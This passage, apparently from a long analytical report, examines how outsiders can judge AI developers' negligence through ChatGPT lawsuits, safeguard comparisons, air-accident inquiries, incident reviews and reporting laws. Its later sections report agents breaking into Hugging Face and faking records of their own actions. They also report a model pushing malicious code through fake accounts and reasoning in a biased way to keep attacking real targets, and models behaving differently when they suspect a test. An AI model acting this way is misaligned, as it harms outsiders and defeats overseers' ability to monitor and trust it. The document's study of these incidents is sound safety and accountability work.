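A developer that lacks a cheap safeguard most of its rivals use should explain why. Outsiders can often find evidence of such a gap without anyone's permission by trying the same request on several products.

They can also compare how a product handles different kinds of requests. The Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of copyrighted books, and that it refused to make an image of a famous person when Adam asked for one. They argue that OpenAI could have made it end conversations about suicide in the same way. The comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to make a model refuse, but refusing may not have been the right response, because someone in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot stops talking. A request for a book's text is also much easier to recognise than a teenager's growing despair.

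OpenAI had moved away from flat refusals. According to the complaint, in May 2024 it told ChatGPT to give people who talk about suicide a space "to feel heard and understood", and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. They had earlier alleged reckless indifference, but in a *News Alert* (2025) they presented the changes as evidence of intentional misconduct.

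The instructions are better evidence than an anonymous complaint about haste, since a court can compare the versions and see what OpenAI changed and when. But they don't show why OpenAI made the change. A company might make the same change carefully, on the advice of psychologists and after testing how the model would behave, or carelessly, because refusals drove users away. The family would have a much stronger case if it found a message giving the second reason, or found that nobody had tested the new instructions.

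Comparison with rivals may even help OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company has since added parental controls, reminders to take a break and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and that it claims "many other AI products lack" such protections. But *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a company can be negligent even if its whole industry is no better. A safeguard may also exist without working well. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections for teenagers did not work as intended.

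### What the company knew about one user

Developers also get warnings about particular people. The Raines allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems still never ended a conversation.

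One flagged message would prove little about whether the developer was negligent. OpenAI reported more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to a plaintiffs' filing in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). If one user in 1,000 sent a flagged message in a given week, that would be 700,000 people, far too many for staff to review. But very few of them would have sent 20 such messages, and a careful company could have reviewed the users with the most flags first.

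If the system produced the flags while Adam was alive, OpenAI had months of specific warnings. If someone calculated the scores afterwards, they show only that OpenAI had a tool that could have warned it.

The Raines add that the last photograph Adam sent, on the morning he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A careful company might have failed to detect that danger, but ignoring hundreds of flags would be much harder to excuse.

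In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Gizmodo reported that the company also blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use".

His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, but not to how carefully OpenAI worked. OpenAI could not make the same argument about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had no history of mental health problems, according to his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). The 100 referrals are relevant to care because they show that one safeguard worked many times. But they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which makes it hard for OpenAI to call what followed unforeseeable.

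OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family quoted Adam's chats selectively. This is a risk with any long record. The family can pick out dozens of messages, from thousands, in which the chatbot encouraged him, and OpenAI can pick out 100 in which it told him to get help. Outsiders would have to read the whole transcript to see which passages were typical and what the chatbot said in the days before he died.

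The suits over two shootings also depend on what OpenAI knew. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida, which is also suing, relies on chat logs connected to the shooting, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The logs can show what the gunman typed, but a court would need OpenAI's own records to learn whether a system flagged it or an employee read it.

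In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI admits that its system flagged the shooter's account and that employees read her messages eight months before the killings. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that the company was watching, but they do have to prove that banning her without calling the police was unreasonable, given what the reviewers had read. In the Florida case, the plaintiff may first have to show that a careful company would have noticed the gunman.

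Some employees reportedly advised calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, a specific warning that is potentially strong evidence of negligence. But suppose reviewers recommend calling the police about 400 users a year, managers turn down 300 of the requests, and one of those 300 users later kills someone. That user's file will look damning to anyone who knows about the killing. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to compare the file with a sample of the other 299, with the names removed. If it was plainly among the most alarming, the managers were probably careless. If it looked like most of the others, the dispute is about whether the threshold for calling the police was too high for everyone. The conversations that a judge ordered OpenAI to release in December 2026 can show what information its reviewers had, but not how the Tumbler Ridge account compared with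 the others they flagged.

### Speed of response

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The quick rollback suggests that OpenAI was monitoring the model and was willing to withdraw it. But it is weak evidence of care before release, since the company had just overridden its testers. How fast a developer can respond also depends on the problem. OpenAI still had the old version and could switch back to it, while a developer that has to retrain a model may need weeks, however hard it works.

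Outsiders can often see when a product changed, but it is harder for them to tell when the developer learned of the problem. A company that seems to respond within days of the first news report may have known for months.

A public complaint can establish the latest date by which a developer knew of a problem. After people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexually explicit images of others without their consent, officials opened an investigation on January 14, 2026. On January 23, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand stronger action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Neither step is a finding that xAI was careless. But after receiving the letter, xAI could no longer say it was unaware of the problem, so images that Grok produced in February are stronger evidence against it than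 similar ones from early January. Comparing weekly counts of such images with a list of the changes xAI made would show whether it responded seriously.

### Withheld and missing records

A developer that destroys or alters records after a failure probably expects them to hurt its case. It may be hiding carelessness, or something else, such as a false statement to investors. Records also disappear innocently, because companies routinely delete old data.

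A formal request to keep records makes an innocent explanation for losing them less likely. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to retain its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If those records now went missing, the company could hardly blame routine deletion. Intent also matters in American federal courts. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company that lost them only if it meant to keep them from the other side. The European directive's presumption against developers that fail to disclose required evidence is harsher, because it applies whatever their reasons.

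Keeping records secret is much weaker evidence against a developer than destroying them, because careful companies also keep secrets. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. By December 2025 his family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Privacy is a less convincing reason to seal material that the family wants made public.

The Raines have also had to wait for the court. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 California cases against OpenAI, including theirs, into one proceeding, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order in San Francisco Superior Court put the cases on hold until a trial judge was appointed. Until then, the plaintiffs could not ask the court to force OpenAI to hand over documents. By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San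 Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all. The lawsuits are still pending, and the claims about flags, overruled staff and weakened instructions remain allegations.

The combined proceeding could produce better evidence than a single case, because lawyers can compare how OpenAI's systems treated 33 people. If the systems flagged most of them repeatedly and the company did nothing, OpenAI will struggle to blame a rare glitch. But all 33 cases allege that ChatGPT did harm, so a court estimating how often the safeguards failed would also need data on users who showed similar signs of distress and got help.

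### Proving deception instead of carelessness

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states argue the harms were foreseeable but mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They object to statements that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and to an allegedly broken pledge of more computing power for safety research. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI has replied that no system can be perfect and that it continues to add safeguards.

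To prove deception, a state compares what the developer did with what it told the public, not with what a reasonable developer would have done. Developer C could lose such a case if it completed 700 hours of outside testing but advertised 1,000. Developer B, though careless, would win if it had truthfully advertised "one short automated test".

The same record can therefore be stronger evidence in one kind of case than in the other. OpenAI's pledge on computing power, which the Raines put at 20% of its total, is easy to check if the company has to produce its usage figures. A large shortfall would be good evidence of a broken promise and could support a claim of deception, but it would be very weak evidence of whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly for conversations with teenagers.

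A missing test is often more useful to a state than to a victim. A victim has to show that a reasonable developer would have run the test and that the test would probably have prevented her injury. A state that challenges a safety claim as unfounded can argue that the developer had no basis for the claim without the test. The state usually does not have to trace a particular death to a particular advertisement, but it needs a claim definite enough to contradict. A court can compare "safe for children over 12" with test results, while a word like "trustworthy" gives OpenAI more room to argue.

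Dates also matter because what a developer knows changes over time. Suppose OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers in January and learned in March that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. The January statement may have been honest, but repeating it in April would not be. In a negligence case, the court would instead ask what OpenAI did about the weakness after March.

If the states win, customers will have reason to distrust OpenAI's statements about safety, but they may not know whether it tests its models less carefully than its rivals do. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, may be more informative because it combines consumer protection claims with product liability and other injury claims. A jury there could find that OpenAI misled people but was not negligent, or the reverse. Iowa has made a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix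 note that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, so they may reach different conclusions from similar records.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these kinds of evidence by how strongly they suggest carelessness. The figures are invented, and each row starts from a 20% chance that the developer was careless.

| Evidence | Chance if careless | Chance if careful | Likelihood ratio | Probability of carelessness afterwards |
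|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers received a warning about the specific risk that later caused the harm, and did nothing | 20% | 1% | 20 | 83% |
| The developer released a model that had failed its own safety limit | 15% | 1% | 15 | 79% |
| It destroyed or altered records after the harm | 3% | 0.3% | 10 | 71% |
| It lacked a cheap safeguard that most rivals used | 40% | 8% | 5 | 56% |
| It took weeks to stop a harm that it knew about and could have stopped in days | 45% | 15% | 3 | 43% |
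| It cut planned testing short | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Employees complained in general terms about haste | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |

A specific warning followed by inaction comes first because it rules out the usual excuses, that nobody foresaw the danger or that a precaution failed. A careful developer that decides a warning is mistaken normally leaves some trace of having looked into it.

The Raines' best evidence is therefore the 377 flagged messages, if OpenAI's system flagged them at the time and nobody acted on them. The week of testing in 2024 has had more publicity, but it belongs near the bottom of the table, and it concerned other dangers. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also have a specific warning, but OpenAI responded to it by banning the shooter, so they have to argue that the ban was not enough. For the GPT-4o update, the testers' vague unease is weak evidence, but the lack of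 a test for a risk that staff had already discussed is closer to the top row.

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If ten employees complained about haste and we treated their complaints as independent, the combined ratio would be about 6, and the probability of carelessness would rise to 61%. But people who work on the same launch complain about the same deadline, and most AI companies are in a hurry, so ten complaints may be hardly stronger evidence than one. If managers read and ignored a dated email warning that the safeguards fail in long conversations with suicidal users, that email would be stronger evidence than all ten complaints.

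## Investigations after the event

In a lawsuit, records come out slowly, and each side looks for the ones that help its case. After an air crash, investigators with no stake in the lawsuits collect the evidence first. They want to prevent the next crash, so they look for causes and leave the courts to decide who was at fault.

### How an air accident inquiry works

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the companies. After a major crash it sends a team of specialists, who take control of the wreckage, collect maintenance and training records and interview witnesses. Its laboratory reads the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder, which airliners must carry. If a company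 withholds evidence, the board can issue a subpoena.

The board lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions take part because the investigators need help from the people who built and flew the aircraft. These parties lend engineers but may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not release what they learn without permission. The investigators put their factual reports in a public file. The board's members then vote on a "probable cause", often more than a year after the accident, and recommend changes.

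On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 Max 9 flown by Alaska Airlines. Investigators recovered the panel and found that four bolts meant to hold it had been missing before take-off. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, but Boeing had no record of who did it. The cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident. When Boeing gave reporters unreleased details during the inquiry, the National Transportation Safety Board cut off its access to the investigators' information. In 2025 the board found that the accident was probably caused by Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers.

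### Why investigators leave out blame

A passenger who sued Boeing could not show a jury the National Transportation Safety Board's finding about the company, even though it sounds like a finding of negligence. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board interprets this in its regulations as barring its conclusions, but lawyers may still use its investigators' factual reports. Investigators may testify about what they found but not about what they think caused the crash.

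The rule is mainly meant to encourage candour. A mechanic who expects a statement to decide a lawsuit will talk to a lawyer before an investigator, and a manufacturer with the same expectation will lend fewer engineers. The separation also lets the board recommend a precaution that nobody could reasonably have thought of before the crash, without implying that someone should have.

But this makes the board's conclusions less useful for judging fault. The board does not have to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, or whether the company should have known it was needed. A finding of "inadequate training" could mean training that no careful manufacturer would accept, or training that seemed good enough until the accident. Victims have to hire their own experts to examine the same evidence and answer those questions. Customers and journalists may use the board's conclusions however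 they like, but the conclusions don't answer those questions for them either.

### The records an AI inquiry needs

After an AI model fails, an investigator has only records to examine. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out which records an investigator would need. Like aviation investigators, they treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they divide into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices, such as the training data, the model's standing instructions and the software around it. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had in that case. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes, such as misreading what it was asked to do.

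Suppose an agent sends a user's private files to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so. The page is a contextual factor. The developer's failure to screen incoming text is a system factor, and the agent's failure to tell a web page from its user's instructions is a cognitive error. To find all three, an investigator needs:

- activity logs, which include the user's requests, the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts
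- documentation of how the developer trained and set up the system, and access to the system itself
- information about the tools, including what the agent had permission to do with them and whether they worked properly.

Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material, because reporting to them is voluntary and much of it is sensitive.

The documentation and the tool permissions are more useful than the logs for judging the developer's care. The logs establish what happened, but the other two may show that the developer gave an agent far more access than the task required. Even if an investigator used all three to work out exactly why an agent failed, they could still need internal messages and interviews to learn whether an employee had predicted the failure.

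METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed inquiries that would go further. By May 2026, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, which METR published that July. Developers would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. Ideally, they could also see what happens when the developer removes part of the training data. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

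The search of the training records may be the most valuable part of the investigation for judging fault. If the same behaviour appeared hundreds of times during training, the developer had the warning in its own files and would have to explain why nobody looked, or why nobody acted.

### Running the same model again

AI investigators can often rerun something close to the original incident many times, which aviation investigators can't do with a crash. In a method Anthropic calls resampling, they restart the model from a chosen point in the record of the incident, change one thing, such as an instruction or a piece of evidence, and see whether the model behaves differently. By repeating this many times with and without a precaution, they can estimate whether the precaution would have made a difference.

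Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an agent attacks a stranger's computer in 60 of 100 reruns, but in only 12 of 100 when its instructions say which computers it may access. Omitting that instruction raised the chance of an attack by 48 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points (it would be about 23 with only 25 reruns of each version). If the instruction never causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened, it would have prevented 48 of every 60 attacks, so there is an 80% chance that it would have prevented the real one. That is enough for a victim who must show that the omission probably caused the harm.

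Those 48 points apply to an agent that is already on the brink of an attack. The developer had to decide about the instruction before then, so they are not the P in Hand's formula. If only one task in 10,000 gets that far, the instruction lowers the chance of an attack by about 0.005 percentage points per task. Leaving it out might still be careless, since adding a sentence of instructions takes almost no effort. But a precaution that would certainly have stopped a particular accident may have seemed hardly worthwhile before it happened.

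Anthropic used reruns to study incidents in which its models gained access to real companies' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside firm. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. None of the instructions stated which systems the models could attack. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic reran it with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clear limits on the exercise would therefore probably have helped, though perhaps less with Claude Mythos 5, which changed course only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

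Reruns can also show that a good outcome may have been lucky. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into outsiders' systems, realised that they were real and stopped. It kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped only by luck. An outsider who counts only completed harms would miss such a case.

The reruns also helped change Anthropic's account of what had gone wrong. On July 30, 2026, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After rerunning the models and studying their reasoning and internal activity, it concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Anthropic had first placed most of the responsibility on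 the faulty setup, but it now places more of it on the models it trained.

Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A new monitor that reads records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real stakes. Results like these help a court decide causation, but they are less helpful on negligence if the safeguard did not exist at the time.

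Investigators can't rerun the model if the developer has deleted it or locked it away. They may also be unable to reproduce the original conditions. Reruns usually take place in a simulation to avoid repeating the attack. A model that detects the simulation may attack more readily because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it identifies the scenario as a likely ethics test. A rerun also can't reproduce how the company's staff would have responded. Investigators can measure whether an alert would have appeared, but they can only estimate whether a busy engineer would have acted on it.

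### METR's review of the Hugging Face attack

The two most prominent AI inquiries of 2026 both concern tests rather than products in public use, and the testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The inquiries are therefore better evidence of how carefully organisations run dangerous tests than of how well they protect ordinary customers.

In July 2026, during a test on hacking problems, a large group of agents running OpenAI's models cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood carried out the review, which appeared on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

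The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

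OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material dated from July 7 or later. The reviewers agreed to answer seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they received and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. It also excluded three topics METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour.

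The reviewers could not run the main unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the reviewers from testing whether a different instruction or safeguard would have stopped this one.

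Agents had also faked part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. The cases METR found were all small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

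METR established some facts that bear on whether OpenAI took enough care. The agents' instructions required them to solve each problem by one specified method, so OpenAI had set some limits. But the test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the problems could not be solved that way, and METR found that impossible problems led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI has since reported that, before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 problems. It therefore had some evidence that it was giving very persistent agents tasks they couldn't finish, and it already knew that models sometimes cheat.

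### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The most important evidence about OpenAI's care comes from the company itself rather than from METR's review. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. The team made some repairs, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant.

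The observations in late May may amount to a specific warning that OpenAI ignored, depending on what the team reported, to whom, and why the report went no further. Employees' messages would show this, but METR's review covered nothing before June 26. OpenAI chose that date because a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems that day, but METR had no mandate to verify this.

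OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but that estimate is for the system in use in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident. To judge the omission fairly, an outsider would need to know whether the monitors available in early July would also have caught the incident.

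OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for switching off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure how well a model can hack. That excuse doesn't cover the monitors, since they can watch a test without changing its result. OpenAI already had them, so running them would mainly have required computing power. On the published evidence, leaving them off is the strongest sign that OpenAI was careless. The escape itself is a weaker sign, because it exploited flaws that nobody had previously known about. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests of this kind with its most capable models.

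OpenAI comes close to admitting fault when it writes in its post that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Forlini quotes nearly the same sentence from the technical report that OpenAI published that day, but with "could" instead of "should". A signal that could have triggered an earlier response may still have looked unimportant to a careful person at the time. If the signal should have triggered one, someone probably fell short, though OpenAI could deny this by pointing to its mention of hindsight.

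### Disagreement over the terms

Journalists judged OpenAI more harshly than the reviewers did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Forlini criticised OpenAI's report for omitting the exact instructions the company had given the agents, and found it less technical than Hugging Face's report from a month earlier. METR described the instructions only in general terms.

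METR praised OpenAI for sharing so much so quickly and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and did remove some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says it identified in the report every cut that was important to its conclusions. It also says it needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

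An air accident investigator does not have to make that compromise. When Boeing broke the rules of the inquiry into its aircraft, the safety board could restrict Boeing's access to information. If OpenAI had done the same, METR could only have refused to continue or complained in public. METR checked its findings on how the agents behaved against a large body of records, so outsiders can give those findings considerable weight. But the review does not clear OpenAI of negligence, because it did not examine whether OpenAI had taken adequate care.

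For the investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, the company later agreed to broader terms with METR. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

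### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026 AISI ran a different dangerous test, a hacking exercise that gave several models live internet access with some safety filters switched off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the activity within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

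In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas" created for the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether that was an honest mistake, and whether better information would have prevented the attack.

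*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this. On a long task, software periodically replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly whether the attack was allowed.

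With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find those three attacks worrying, since a reliable model would have obeyed every time. But the other 22 runs are just as important for judging whether a precaution would have made a difference. A plain prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers added the prohibition on top of 16 other changes, so we don't know what effect it would have alone. They also put it in the summary, while a tester would normally put it in the original instructions,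 where it might work better.

AISI also examined the model's excuses. Mythos 5 often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. AISI listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one it found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. It suspects the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish the task. An honest mistake would more likely have produced errors in both directions.

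To find out whether the behaviour was unique to this incident, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
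| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The large differences suggest that such attacks are not inevitable in advanced models. But the table doesn't reliably show which developer took more care. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might have attacked if it had been easier. The newer Anthropic models usually wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but they were also much better at recognising that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's later models are safer or just better at spotting tests. Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fake, so it may have assumed that nobody could get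 hurt.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's study of the earlier incidents provides some evidence for the training explanation, since adding more training exercises on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This evidence would make it harder for Anthropic to say that no known technique could have prevented the fault.

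It is harder to decide whether Anthropic should have found the problem before release. It had noticed milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models and described them in its published test results, so this general kind of failure was foreseeable. But Anthropic acknowledged in its study of the earlier incidents that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Outsiders don't know whether other developers were running such a test by mid-2026. Now that both organisations have described it in detail, a developer that skips it will have a much weaker excuse.

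AISI's own care also matters, because it designed the test and chose to connect it to the internet. It has acknowledged that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. It is clear without 100 reruns that agents with no internet connection could not have reached the maintainer, and AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in such tests. Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on the model and mostly leave these matters to AISI's other publications. AISI both ran the test and investigated the incident, and it worked closely with the model's developer. It is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

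### What new reporting laws will reveal

Both inquiries depended on organisations that chose to cooperate. New laws will force some disclosure, mostly to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

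The California law covers fewer incidents than its term for them suggests. It mainly covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and stolen models or a loss of control that injures someone. A chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide would probably not count. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception indicates a greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify.

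California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Officials will be able to see whether one developer has far more incidents than its rivals, but customers will learn only the industry's total. The reports may still help establish fault later because, like a public complaint, they show that the developer knew of a problem by a certain date.

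The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code did not explain how to carry out this analysis or what information to base it on. Because a single death is enough to require a report, European officials should receive accounts of cases that California's law does not cover, but these reports are also largely confidential.

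Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An auditor who compares a company's test records with its safety framework can find a broken promise before anyone gets hurt, and without the distraction of a known disaster. An auditor could also check things that customers never see, such as whether the company's monitors were running during its most dangerous tests. But an audit that only checked whether a company kept its promises would pass Developer B, which promised almost nothing.

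## Punishing bad outcomes without finding fault

Investigations take months, and a company can limit what the investigators see. Outsiders could avoid these problems by punishing a developer whenever its model does serious harm, whatever the cause. Economists who study price-fixing have shown that such a rule can stop everyone from cheating even if nobody ever finds out who did what.

### How price wars hold a cartel together

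Firms in a cartel agree to sell less so that the price stays high, but each is tempted to secretly sell more than its share. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how a cartel can survive this temptation when its members can't see one another's output.

In their model, several firms sell the same product. Each firm sees only its own output and the market price, which depends on the firms' total output and on random changes in demand. When the price drops, either a firm has cheated or demand has fallen.

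The firms follow a trigger strategy. They hold back output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. They then all produce as much as they would in ordinary competition for a fixed number of weeks and then return to the agreement.

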